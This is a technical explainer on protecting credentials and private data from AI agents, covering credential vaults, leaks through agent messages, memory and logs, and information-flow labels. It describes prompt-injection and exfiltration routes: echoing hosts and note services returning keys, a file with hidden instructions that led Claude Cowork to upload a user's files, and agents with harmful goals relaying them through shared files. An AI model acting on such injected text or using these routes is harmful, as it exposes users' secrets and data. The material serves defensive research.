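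Managed Agents have a separate route for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. When Claude calls such a tool, a proxy receives a token tied to the session, fetches the matching credentials from the vault and calls the service. Anthropic says the harness never receives the credentials either, so a fault in the harness cannot put them into a context window.

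Pluto Security, relying partly on Anthropic's description, reported that vault secrets never enter the sandbox. Its tests confirmed that the agent could read everything else: environment variables, attached files and the system prompt. The vault does not protect a key that a developer puts in any of these places.

One of the readable variables held a signed pass that the sandbox uses to identify itself to the proxy. The pass listed every host the sandbox could reach, including six Anthropic hosts the customer had not configured, so an attacker could learn from it where to send stolen data. Pluto Security tried the pass from a different container, and the proxy rejected it, probably because it also checks the network address a request comes from.

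### Can the agent read its Git token?

Agents that write code usually work on a repository, a project folder managed by the version-control program Git. Anthropic's April 2026 description of Managed Agents left unclear how safe the repository's access token is. According to the description, the system uses the token to copy the repository into the sandbox at the start and to "wire it into the local git remote", the saved address that Git uses for later downloads and uploads.

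Git keeps this address in a text file inside the repository, and a common way to automate login is to include the token in the address. If Anthropic did that, the agent could upload code "without the agent ever handling the token itself", as described, but any program in the sandbox could read the token from the file, even though the token would not be in the agent's context window.

According to Anthropic's current documentation page, *Accessing GitHub*, the system uses the token to copy the repository and upload changes, and Anthropic's API does not repeat the token in responses. This protects the token from someone who queries the API, but the page does not establish whether code in the sandbox can read it.

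Anthropic's *Claude API skill* is a set of reference files for coding agents that comes with Claude Code. According to a June 2026 version of its file *Managed Agents*, the token Git uses is never placed inside the container. Git's requests go through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after they leave the sandbox, and code in the container "cannot read or exfiltrate it". The skill's file on tools gives the same account.

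So by Anthropic's account, the agent cannot read the token. Either "wire" was a loose description of the proxy, or Anthropic changed the design after April. A customer can partly check this by printing the remote's address from inside the sandbox, which would reveal a token written into the address but not one stored elsewhere.

### The Corvic experiments

In September 2026, Corvic AI tested the credential vault it sells for agents. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run from inside the platform's Python sandbox. In this system, code refers by name to a connector, which is a stored record of a service's address and key. The vault then adds the key to requests for that address.

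Each experiment used one connector and a fixed set of probes. The researchers wrote down the secure outcome for each probe before running it. The first experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic data service. The code searched its environment variables, twelve files where programs often keep credentials, and the folders where systems usually attach secrets. It also tried the metadata services of Amazon's and Google's clouds. The second experiment used a connector for GitHub and checked whether the code could see the key in its own outgoing request.

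In both experiments, the code also contacted echo services, which are public websites that send back a copy of each request they receive. If the vault had attached the key to every outgoing request, these sites would have returned it to the sandbox. The code called unrelated services to see whether the key would go to them too.

A sandbox with no network connection would pass most of these probes because it would leak nothing, so the researchers included a request that had to succeed. The code queried GitHub for the account's details without supplying a key, and GitHub returned them, which means the vault had added the key on the way.

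All 16 probes the researchers scored had the expected security outcome. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained anything that looked like a key, and none of the twelve files existed. The request the code prepared for GitHub held no key, so the vault must have added the key outside the code's view. Three echo services replied without returning any key. OpenAI's service, which the code called as an unrelated destination, replied that the request had no authentication. The metadata services did not answer within six seconds.

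The FRED connector failed because the vault was set up to put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address. FRED therefore replied that the key was missing. The researchers scored this as a functional failure, not a security failure, because no key leaked. However, the failure weakens the first experiment. The successful GitHub call shows that the vault was supplying a key during a run in which echo services received none. The FRED run has no such call, so it doesn't show that the vault had attached a working key to anything.

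Kenney and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They chose the 16 probes themselves, did not repeat them to measure variation, and showed successful authentication for only one connector. They searched for keys by matching common formats, which can miss keys in unusual formats, and an unanswered request does not prove that a network is isolated. They did not examine how the vault encrypts and stores keys, or how it separates one customer from another. They also did not test redirects, where a site directs the caller to repeat the request at another address, or an approved destination controlled by an attacker.

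The probes were a fixed list, whereas a capable agent would adapt each attempt to the previous reply, so a clean result is evidence only about the routes tried. The researchers think the most valuable next step is to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against the vault.

They also used their own judgment to score eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale up to 25. The threat from a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The threat from a connector with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because an agent can still misuse a powerful key that it cannot see.

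### When the destination repeats the request

The echo services in the Corvic experiments were not approved destinations, so a working vault did not send them the key. But an approved destination that repeats requests can expose it. The agent's code sends a request containing the placeholder, the proxy checks the host and inserts the real key, and the host replies with a copy of what it received. The proxy passes the reply to the sandbox, where the code reads the key. The code can therefore get the key with one permitted request, even though the proxy sends the key only where the developer allowed it.

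Even a harmless destination can send the key back to the agent. Docker gives the example of an error message that repeats the request's headers. The risk is greater if the proxy also inserts keys into the request body. For example, an injected instruction could have an agent save a note containing the placeholder to a note-taking service it is allowed to use. The proxy would replace the placeholder with the key, the service would store the note as usual, and the agent could then open the note and read the key. Anthropic calls the body "the broader exposure surface" because agents often assemble it from content they are working with. Anthropic's proxy inserts keys into both headers and body by default, but developers can restrict it to headers.

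Some services exchange a program's long-lived key for a session token, which the program uses for later requests. Anthropic's proxy replaces values only in outgoing requests, so the session token reaches the sandbox in readable form. The agent still lacks the original key, but it holds a credential that may give access to the same account. Anthropic advises developers to make this exchange themselves and store the token in the vault.

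When Docker's proxy inserts a custom secret into a request, it searches the response for that secret and masks it, including in three common encodings. It also blocks partial responses, which could otherwise deliver the secret in fragments too short to match. Docker warns that this cannot guarantee secrecy. The filter misses a secret that a service splits across separate fields, and it does not inspect WebSocket messages. It also does not cover keys for preconfigured services, such as the built-in GitHub connection.

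Masking can also confirm a guess. If an agent sends a guess to a host that echoes requests back, and the guess comes back masked, the agent knows the guess was right. This doesn't help with a long random key, because the agent would have to guess all of it at once, but it could expose a password that someone chose from a dictionary.

A more reliable defence is to approve only destinations that never return the key, which requires checking more than whether the name is trustworthy. Anthropic learned how much an approved host can do when outside researchers reported a flaw in Claude Cowork. Cowork's proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's API, which the product needs to function. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account, and the proxy allowed it because the destination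 was on its list.

Anthropic then changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token. It also concluded that approving a host means approving every function the host offers. The refund assistant's developer therefore has to know whether any of the payment service's functions or error messages repeat the header that carries the key.

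## Copies in messages, memory and logs

A proxy can keep a key away from an agent because the agent never needs to read it, but some agent in a clinic has to read a diagnosis to do its work. Ordinary software can then copy the diagnosis to other agents that don't need it.

Suppose a clinic uses three agents. A coordinator divides the work, a records subagent reads patient files, and a booking agent arranges scans and transport with outside companies. The clinic doesn't want those companies to learn diagnoses, so it gives the booking agent no access to patient files. It then lets the booking agent send emails without review, reasoning that the agent cannot disclose what it never received. One patient has epilepsy and needs a scan.

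### From the file to a colleague

The coordinator asks the records subagent whether the patient needs transport. The subagent replies that she does, because her epilepsy prevents her from driving. The harness copies this reply into the coordinator's context window, where the coordinator can use the reason to infer that a parking space won't help.

The coordinator then asks the booking agent to arrange a car, and includes the summary so that the booking agent won't need to ask for details. The harness may deliver much more than the coordinator wrote. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a documentation page for its agent toolkit, an agent that takes over a conversation sees the whole previous history unless the developer sets a filter. UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, which documents a testing framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes nearly the same default. Both toolkits have a ready-made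 filter that removes tool calls from the history, but these filters would leave in a diagnosis that the coordinator had repeated in an ordinary message.

A summary can also keep a fact and lose the restriction that came with it. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated companies staffed by AI agents. In one simulation, a finance manager leaned towards a discount that nobody had approved, and 137 of 146 first summaries dropped the manager's hedging. A written request to colleagues not to pass on a diagnosis could disappear the same way.

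### Memory and later sessions

The coordinator also saves a note about the patient in shared memory, which all three agents can search. The memory tool makes this copy, so the next agent doesn't have to open the file again.

The harness saves the full record that the file-reading tool returned. In the design Anthropic describes for Managed Agents, the harness writes every event to a log outside the context window. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and carries on from the last event. The log also keeps material that the harness has cut from the context window to save space, so a diagnosis removed this way is still in the system, and the harness can fetch it later.

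A month later, the patient needs a routine blood test at an outside laboratory. The booking agent starts a new session with an empty context window, and the harness loads the shared note so the patient doesn't have to repeat herself. The note gives the agent her diagnosis again, even if the clinic has since started filtering messages.

*Are You Sure?* (2026) models a case in which a secretary agent schedules a health appointment, then books a flight and enters "recent heart surgery" under the airline's special requirements without asking the user. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) tests for such disclosures using invented people, each with more than 100 stored attributes. It finds that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may volunteer stored details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

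Stored data can also reach a different user. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a private budget saved in one user's session and repeated in another's. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which this kind of leak came from searching all users' entries together. Each of three changes blocked it: keeping a separate store for each user, limiting the search to the user's own entries, and checking who owns each result before the model reads it.

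Switching off the memory tool may not be enough. The survey also reports on agents that researchers had given harmful goals. With the memory tool disabled, some of them passed the goals to later agents through shared files.

### Logs and error reports

While the booking agent is arranging the car, its booking tool crashes on a badly formatted date. An error-reporting program collects the data the tool was holding and sends it to a monitoring service so that an engineer can find the fault. That data includes the text of the request, which contains the diagnosis.

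Sentry is a company that sells such monitoring. Its *Data Privacy* says that its agent integrations record prompts, model responses and the results of tool calls unless the customer turns this off. The default filter for this material replaces email addresses, card and bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and access tokens, but it would not remove a diagnosis written in plain words. For Python programs, Sentry also sends the value of every local variable at the point of failure by default, without filtering.

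A log becomes an input when a component reads it, for example when the clinic asks a coding agent to investigate the crash. Printed output reaches the model more directly, because an agent's harness normally passes along whatever a script prints. Programmers often have a script print its data while they test it.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. It found 1,371 credential leaks due to carelessness, 1,007 of them from printed or logged output. One skill for Google's office software printed the user's login tokens, which put them in the context window.

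This may be much rarer elsewhere. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) searched another marketplace and flagged 433 skills that seemed to print a credential. Manual checks confirmed only 22, and the paper estimated about 125 more from a sample of less clear cases. The combined total is about 0.3% of the marketplace, compared with about 2% of the sample studied by Chen and colleagues. Part of the gap may be due to method, since Chen's team ran the skills and could catch secrets that appear only at run time.

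Each of these copies has its own settings. In *Sensitive data in logs*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user had turned off traces, one kind of record, and found the same information in a separate log. Kenney and colleagues write that a key pasted into a chat can end up in the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages, and that the damage is then hard to limit because those systems exist to retain and retrieve data.

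### What AgentLeak measured

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how often agents share data that a task doesn't require. They wrote 1,000 tasks, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and gave them to five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. After excluding 21 failed runs, they had 4,979 traces, or records of what the agents wrote. Each trace covers one model doing one task twice, first as a single agent and then as a coordinator with one worker.

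Each task came with a list of sensitive fields, typically 29, and typically required three of them. Two experts from the relevant profession judged which fields were necessary. Any other field that appeared in a channel, even in paraphrase, counted as a violation. To find violations, the researchers searched for planted markers and for formatted identifiers such as card numbers, and then had a small language model look for paraphrases. An expert who reviewed 100 of the detected violations agreed with 94.

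The benchmark distinguishes seven channels, and the researchers measured three of them at scale:

| Channel | Example from the clinic | Evidence | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | The reply to the patient | 4,979 traces | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | The coordinator's request for a car | 4,979 traces | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | The note about the patient | 4,979 traces | 46.7% |
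| Tool inputs | The text sent to the booking tool | 100 tasks per model | 62–86%, depending on the model |
| Logs | The error report | 100 tasks per model | Higher than for tool inputs |
| Tool outputs | The patient's file | A demonstration | No rate |
| Saved files | A letter on the clinic's disk | A demonstration | No rate |

El Yagoubi and colleagues summarise the result as 57.8% for internal channels and 27.2% for final outputs. The 57.8% is the average of the rates for messages and memory, not a share of runs. A violation occurred in at least one of those two channels in 68.8% of runs, the same as for messages alone, because memory violations almost never occurred without a message violation.

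They also write that an audit of final outputs would miss 41.7% of violations. That figure is actually the share of all traces (2,076 of 4,979) in which the final output had no violation but an internal channel did. The audit would miss about 60% of the traces that had a violation somewhere.

Attacks made little difference to how often messages contained violations. Violations appeared in 69.3% of runs on the half of tasks with no attacker, compared with 66.3% under the strongest attacks. The rate varied far more between models, from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large.

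A separate test of four popular agent frameworks found a rate of only 28–35% for messages. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the absence of attacks, but that can't explain the difference, because they measured the 69.3% without attacks too. The rate evidently depends heavily on the tasks and the set-up, so neither figure is a good prediction for another system.

### What the rates say about harm

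In the internal channels, a violation means that an agent sent another agent, or saved to memory, information that the task didn't require. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as a breach of policy that raises the risk of a leak, and do not claim that an unauthorized person saw the data. They score each channel as yes or no for the whole run, so one email address counts as much as a complete medical history.

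Users saw violations less often when two agents divided the work. Final outputs contained violations in 27.2% of the two-agent runs and 43.2% of the single-agent runs, although the researchers note that more structured prompts may explain part of the difference. They claim that two agents increase total exposure 1.6 times, but this compares three channels with one, because a single agent has no other agent to message.

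In a smaller experiment on 120 tasks, the researchers added a program that masked unneeded fields in messages and memory. Internal violations fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but violations in final outputs stayed at about 8%. The internal copies therefore don't seem to have caused many of the leaks to users within a single task, though each condition had only about ten leaks, which is too few to rule out a small effect.

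An internal copy can remove the basis of a guarantee even when no outsider learns anything. The clinic had stopped reviewing the booking agent's emails because that agent never received diagnoses. Now that the coordinator's message has given it one, the patient's privacy depends on how the model behaves, and nobody at the clinic knows this. Checking the emails might not reveal the problem, because the agent could send hundreds of harmless ones before it mentions epilepsy.

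AgentLeak shows how often models pass on unneeded data when nothing prevents it. Its main runs didn't try to isolate the worker, so it doesn't measure how often isolation fails in this way. Still, its results are reason enough not to rely on the coordinator's discretion to keep a diagnosis from the booking agent.

However, masking reduced the share of tasks completed in the 120-task experiment from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly where the agents had a legitimate need to share data. *MNC* (2026) proposes a more selective filter. It compares several versions of a message, such as a full explanation, a redacted summary, a single derived fact or a handle, discards those that are insufficient for the task, and chooses among the rest by risk. The booking agent, for example, needs to know only that the patient can't drive, although even that is a clue to her condition.

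### When agents may share data

Because the clinic runs all three agents, perhaps on the same model and servers, a developer might treat them as parts of one program and let them share data freely. El Yagoubi and colleagues accept that this can be reasonable if the company fully trusts its agents and secures its logs. They add that it may still be unlawful, because rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limit even internal use of personal data to what is necessary. How the law applies to messages between agents is unsettled.

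In security terms, the objection holds if everything inside the boundary has the same permissions and exposure. This means that every agent is allowed to see the data, no agent reads text from strangers or sends anything out unchecked, and the logs are as well protected as the original file. A group of agents that sorts one person's documents on her own computer and reports only to her can come close to this.

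The clinic's booking agent reads emails from outside companies, any of which could contain a prompt injection. An attacker who takes control of the agent can use whatever is in its context window, and running on the same model as the coordinator doesn't prevent this. If the clinic uses an outside monitoring service, its logs are also outside the trust boundary. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out that when agents belong to different organisations, each organisation sees only its own side of the exchange.

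Agents in one company may also act for people with different permissions. In another simulation by Ma and colleagues, an employee asked an agent for information, and the agent passed the request to a specialist agent with access to restricted personnel, financial or security records. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs, including at least one run with each of the ten models tested, among them GPT-5.6 Terra. The specialist disclosed it to the first agent in 73 runs, and the first agent withheld it from the employee in only three of those.

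The specialist could have asked what the employee was allowed to see, but it never did and used its own judgment of what was sensitive. In the 30 personnel runs, it never revealed anyone's pay, but the employee learned a colleague's performance rating in 21. A search for planted strings caught only 32 of the 70 disclosures, because the agents had paraphrased the rest.

Ma and colleagues deliberately made this workflow vulnerable by telling the specialist to trust internal colleagues and giving it a tool that did not restrict individual fields. The result is therefore not an estimate for real companies. They then changed the workflow to pass the employee's permissions along with the request. In 20 further runs with one model, the employee always got an answer and never received restricted information.

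## Tracking what a component has received

The clinic kept trusting its booking agent because nothing recorded that the agent had received a diagnosis. Labels provide that record by tagging each piece of data with who may read it or how much to trust it. The harness copies the tag to everything derived from that data. If a label limits the patient's file to clinic staff, the same limit applies to the coordinator's summary, the note in shared memory and the context window of any agent that reads either. When the booking agent tries to email a taxi company, a program can check the company against the label and block the email, even if the email never mentions epilepsy.

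Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the method in three steps. Tools label data as it enters the system. The harness passes the labels on to whatever the agent makes from the data. Before each tool call, an ordinary program called a policy engine inspects the labels and allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. The model takes no part in that decision, so persuading it doesn't change the result.

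### How labels combine

A text drawn from two documents needs a single label. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, chooses it using a rule from Denning, who in 1976 arranged labels in a lattice. A lattice is a set of labels ordered by restrictiveness, in which any two labels have a least upper bound, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The combined text gets that label. Data may move only to places with an equal or more restrictive label.

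The simplest lattice has two labels, public and secret, and anything made from public and secret data together is secret. A more useful one lists the permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, the label for a text that draws on both is:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The sign ⊔ means "combine", which here means keeping only the readers on both lists. A could learn about the second document from the text, and D could learn about the first, so neither may read the text. Excluding B as well would be safe but unnecessary, because B may read both documents.

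Microsoft applies this to an inbox. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, whatever it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't answer Marco without asking Alex first. The label prevents an ordinary mistake, with no attacker involved. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

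Trust labels combine in a similar way. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted, because a prompt injection in the source may have shaped the result. A full label has two parts, one for readers and one for trust, and Costa and colleagues describe a policy for each. An agent may take a consequential action only if its decision is based on trusted data, and it may send data only to people on the data's list of readers.

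A system can require both conditions or accept either one. If either is enough, an agent that has read only trusted data may send a secret to anyone, on the assumption that the user intended it. This rule still prevents an injected instruction from triggering the release, but the model could release the secret by mistake.

If the first label is wrong, the mistake carries through everything that follows. FIDES infers an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although one of them may have shared it more widely. GitHub's connector for agents labels files and issues from private repositories as private and trusted, so if a colleague pastes an outsider's text into one, that text would count as trusted too. GitHub's command-line coding agent has experimental support for labels in selected tools, and Microsoft has added labels to its toolkit for building agents.

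### Why one label for the whole context window blocks useful work

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow which variables each line uses. It can't do this inside a language model because any part of the input can influence any part of the output, as Storek, Holzer and colleagues point out in *Information Flow Control* (2026). The harness can't tell whether an email to Marco reflects Priya's figures, so it has to assume that it does. It therefore gives everything the model writes, including tool requests, the combined label of the whole context window.

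After reading Priya's email, Alex's agent therefore can't even ask Marco to lunch. Each document the agent reads after that can remove people from the list of readers but never add them, so after a morning's work the list may contain only Alex.

Costa and colleagues measured how enforcing policies affected the performance of an agent running on GPT-4o, with no attacker present. For a plain agent with one label for its whole context, enforcement cut the share of banking tasks completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of tasks in the messaging program Slack from 93.3% to 20.0%. The share of travel tasks completed hardly fell, because the policy let many travel tools act on untrusted data.

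One response is to estimate which inputs affected the output. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone, so that the response needs only their labels. Storek and colleagues measure how strongly each stretch of input affects an output and use this to calculate an upper bound on the information that passes. They report near-perfect recall on tests of prompt injection and privacy leaks. However, their proof covers only small changes to the actual input, whereas noninterference must hold for every value the secret could have.

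### FIDES: restricted data behind a handle

FIDES avoids the problem by keeping restricted data out of the planning model's context window. The harness compares each tool result's label with the window's current label. If adding the result would make the window's label more restrictive, the harness stores the result and gives the model a handle such as #read_emails_0. It can do this field by field, so the model may see an email's date while the body stays hidden. Willison's design gives the planning model handles for all untrusted data, whereas FIDES hides only data that would make the window's label more restrictive.

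The planning model can pass a handle to another tool, and the harness replaces the handle with the stored content just before the call. This is enough to forward three emails to a colleague, because the same two tool calls are correct whatever the emails contain.

For tasks that depend on the content, the planning model can send a quarantined model a question, a handle, and the required answer type. The harness forces the answer into that type and stores it behind a new handle. If the planning model needs to see the answer, it calls a tool named inspect, which adds the answer and its label to the planning model's context window.

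The label includes the answer's type, so a policy can treat a yes/no answer more leniently than free text. Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can carry, from yes/no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text.

Suppose a user asks the agent to read her three newest emails and add any meeting requested in them to her calendar. In one email, the sender proposes a meeting with Alice and Charlie on Friday at 3pm.

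| Step | What the planning model requests | What it gets to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The three newest emails | The handle #read_emails_0 |
| 2 | A yes/no answer from the quarantined model: does #read_emails_0 contain a meeting request? | The handle #query_llm_0 |
| 3 | The content of #query_llm_0 | "Yes" |
| 4 | The meeting's details, extracted by the quarantined model from #read_emails_0 | The handle #query_llm_1 |
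| 5 | A calendar event built from #query_llm_1 | Nothing from the emails |

The planning model arranges the meeting without receiving the list of attendees or the time. An attacker who wrote one of the emails can influence the plan only through the yes/no answer. However, the quarantined model reads the attacker's text, so the attacker may still get a false meeting into the calendar.

The details behind #query_llm_1 keep their label, so if the calendar sends invitations, a policy can still check whether Alice and Charlie may read the emails that the details came from. This check can be too strict. If three different people sent the three emails and the handle covers all of them, only the user may read all three. The invitation would then need her approval, even if Alice proposed the meeting herself.

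### What an observer of the tool calls can infer

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. To state it, take one particular sequence of tool calls and let g be its combined effect on the stored data. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of that data that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that:

the public part of g(d₁) = the public part of g(d₂)

The secret therefore can't affect what a given sequence of calls writes to public places. But it may affect which sequence the agent carries out, because the definition takes the sequence as given. Noninterference would rule out both effects.

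In the calendar task, a colleague who sees only that a new event has appeared may infer that one of the emails asked for a meeting. If the planning model instead picks from a list (schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the email), anyone who sees the action learns which of the three the email called for. The number of calls can be just as revealing, since if an agent books one brain scan for each patient with epilepsy, the scanning company learns how many such patients there are.

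Costa and colleagues accept these leaks so that an agent can still act after it has touched a secret. They note that the Android phone monitor TaintDroid and some web browsers also allow them. Whether this is reasonable depends on the secret. A few decisions based on a 128-bit key reveal almost nothing about it, but an agent that books an appointment with an epilepsy specialist reveals the diagnosis without copying it.

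The published 2025 tests of FIDES used GPT-4o and o1, which are now far behind current models. The tests ran on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated workplaces, banks and travel agencies, with planted attacks. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, no attacks succeeded against either, and FIDES's task completion rate was on average 8 percentage points higher than the plain agent's, and 16 points higher with o1.

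The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. They also hid data based only on its trust label, not its list of readers, and did not enforce answer types. The tests therefore concern prompt injection and don't show how well handles and yes/no answers protect a secret.

### Labels on files and shell commands

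FIDES relies on tools having predictable effects, such as sending an email. Coding agents do much of their work in a shell, where a single command can start other programs, read hundreds of files and contact several servers. Nobody can reliably predict what such a command will do. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends labels to this case by monitoring each command as it runs.

Flowsh starts every command in a sandbox and gives it the label of the agent's context window. A monitor in the operating system records each file the command opens, and a proxy handles each network connection. Flowsh adds the labels of those files and of the servers the command connects to to the command's own label. If the monitor misses something, Flowsh assumes the command may have read any file and applies the most restrictive label.

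The command's effects then have to pass the policy. Flowsh holds changes to files in a temporary layer until the command finishes. If the policy allows all the changes, Flowsh applies them. Otherwise it asks the user to accept or reject the whole set, since applying only some of them could leave the files inconsistent. Nobody can take back a network request, so the proxy checks each one before sending it. It drops any that the policy forbids, and the agent can ask the user for permission to try again.

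Unlike the clinic's shared memory, Flowsh also stores a label with every file the command changes. If an agent copies a diagnosis into a note, the note is still restricted when another agent opens it in a new session a month later.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks ("knowledge tasks") and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a shell benchmark. They ran each task three times under five defences. In one setting, a perfect approver reviewed any action that the defence could not guarantee to be safe. In the other, no approver was available. For the attacks, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes once the injected text reaches it.

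| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed (approvals per completed task) | Terminal-Bench completed (approvals per completed task) | Both completion rates with nobody to ask | Successful attacks with nobody to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that permits everything | 96.1% (6.7) | 77.5% (9.7) | 94.1% and 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% (5.7) | 64.4% (10.0) | 76.5% and 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
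| Strict sandbox | 47.1% (0) | 1.9% (0) | 47.1% and 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Labels on the context window only | 60.8% (1.8) | 67.8% (9.4) | 35.3% and 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% (1.2) | 67.8% (0.4) | 58.8% and 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

Compared with the permissive sandbox, Flowsh cut approvals by a factor of almost 6 on knowledge tasks and more than 22 on Terminal-Bench, but its completion rate was 8 to 10 percentage points lower. Some of that loss is unrelated to labels, since 21 of its 86 failures on Terminal-Bench came from tasks that need a program to keep running in the background, which Flowsh doesn't support. It also took 17–34% longer per completed task.

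Fewer approval requests should help people notice the ones that matter, since users of Claude Code approved nearly every request they saw. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack. But the perfect approver always recognised an attack, and Kim and colleagues say they haven't tested whether real people decide better with the information Flowsh gives them.

When there is nobody to ask, the tasks that remain difficult are those that combine untrusted and confidential data. Flowsh completed every run that used only trusted data and every run that used only public data, but only 6 of 27 that involved both untrusted and confidential data. Much office work combines the two, because it requires reading a stranger's message and consulting private files to answer it.

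The 0% attack success rate applies only to prompt injection. The tested policy used the weaker requirement, so an agent that had read only trusted data could send confidential files anywhere, whether by mistake or deliberately. The configuration also labelled everything from software package repositories as trusted, so a malicious package that the user asked for could have sent out private files without triggering an approval request. Kim and colleagues note that a stricter policy would catch releases from trusted contexts, but agents would need more approvals and complete fewer tasks.

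### Checking the plan first, or finding a way out

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) addresses over-restriction by having the planning model write its complete plan before any tool runs. The model never sees a tool's output, so each value can keep its own label, and labels don't spread through a shared context window. Later requests can reuse stored results, but the model reads only a description of each, such as "invoice from Acme". The value returns with its original label when the plan runs.

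A checker works through the plan and rejects it if any step would break the policy. It also tracks the data that decides whether a step runs. If a plan includes "if the balance is above 10,000, send an email", the email step inherits the balance's label even when its text is only "Hello". SPA can therefore catch an implicit flow that explicit secrecy permits. SPA also does not return a rejected plan to the model for revision, which prevents the kind of retry loop that Garby and colleagues used to extract a secret from CaMeL.

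This strictness greatly reduces task completion. A quarantined model's answer keeps all the restrictions of its input, even if the answer is only yes or no. On AgentDojo, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks without the checks and 29.0% with them. On a version that spreads each task over several requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. With the checks, attacks succeeded in 0.0% of runs on AgentDojo and 0.2% on the multi-request version. The rates were only 0.4% and 0.3% without the checks, so these attacks hardly tested what the labels add.

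Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, keep a single label for the context window and focus on what an agent can do after a block. They prove that reading more data never lifts a block on sending, because labels can only become more restrictive. Their system instead looks for permitted ways to proceed. It may find that a person or program with the authority can approve that exact call once, or that an approved tool can remove the sensitive part of the data.

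An agent can also avoid the block by reading restricted data in a child branch, which is a temporary copy of itself. The branch starts with the parent's label, because a clean label would let it pass on secrets the parent had already read. It reads the data, returns an answer in a form fixed beforehand, such as a number within set limits or a choice from a list, and is then discarded. The parent never reads the raw text, and its label can stay the same. Discarding the branch does not undo anything it did in the outside world.

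APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. The ways out account for much of the completion rate. On a set of 20 corporate tasks, one model completed 88% with the full system, 56.5% without branches, and 35.0% when the system no longer suggested ways out.

### Releasing part of a secret

A branch's answer, like a "yes" from FIDES's quarantined model, still depends on the data read to produce it. Kravchenko and colleagues state that checking the form of an answer doesn't make it public. Someone has to decide that the answer may have a less restrictive label than its source, a decision called declassification. A developer can limit how much gets out or have a second model judge each release.

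Limiting the size of answers works against any model, however capable or hostile, but only if someone tracks their combined size. Each yes/no answer can double an observer's chance of guessing the secret, so ten well-chosen questions can identify one of 1,000 equally likely diagnoses.

FIDES's labels do not record how many of these answers a component has received. Combining two yes/no type labels gives the same label, because the least upper bound of a label and itself is that label. A context window that holds ten answers therefore has the same type label as a window that holds one, although the ten may identify the diagnosis. A policy that accepts yes/no data because it carries one bit would accept all ten. Costa and colleagues note that a policy can also examine the agent's whole history, so a developer could keep a count for each secret. The count would have to continue across sessions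 and include every component that can ask, or an agent could restart it from zero.

Even a correct count of answers measures only quantity. Answering "Does she have epilepsy?" uses up only one answer, but if the patient has epilepsy, that answer reveals her diagnosis.

A judging model can take meaning into account. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system built around such a model. Ordinary code intercepts every message or document that an agent tries to write to someone else. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, the code gives the protected records and the proposed text to a separate judging model, which returns SAFE or BLOCKED. The judging model doesn't see the conversation in which an attacker may have misled the agent.

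The judge can catch disclosures that any search for copied text would miss. In one attack, someone shares a page of true and invented facts about a patient and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing, but it confirms the entries it leaves. This attack exposed 75.6% of the sensitive items when the agent relied on instructions in its prompt, and 2.3% with FlowSeal. Across all the attacks tested, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3%.

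Shim and colleagues prove that protected information cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless the judge makes a mistake, so the protection depends largely on the judge's accuracy. Against an attack that disguises the request as work on a shared document, 0.5% of sensitive items leaked with the judge, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. When the researchers replaced the judge with a rule that always allowed the release, 24.9% leaked. With a rule that always blocked it, the agent completed no tasks.

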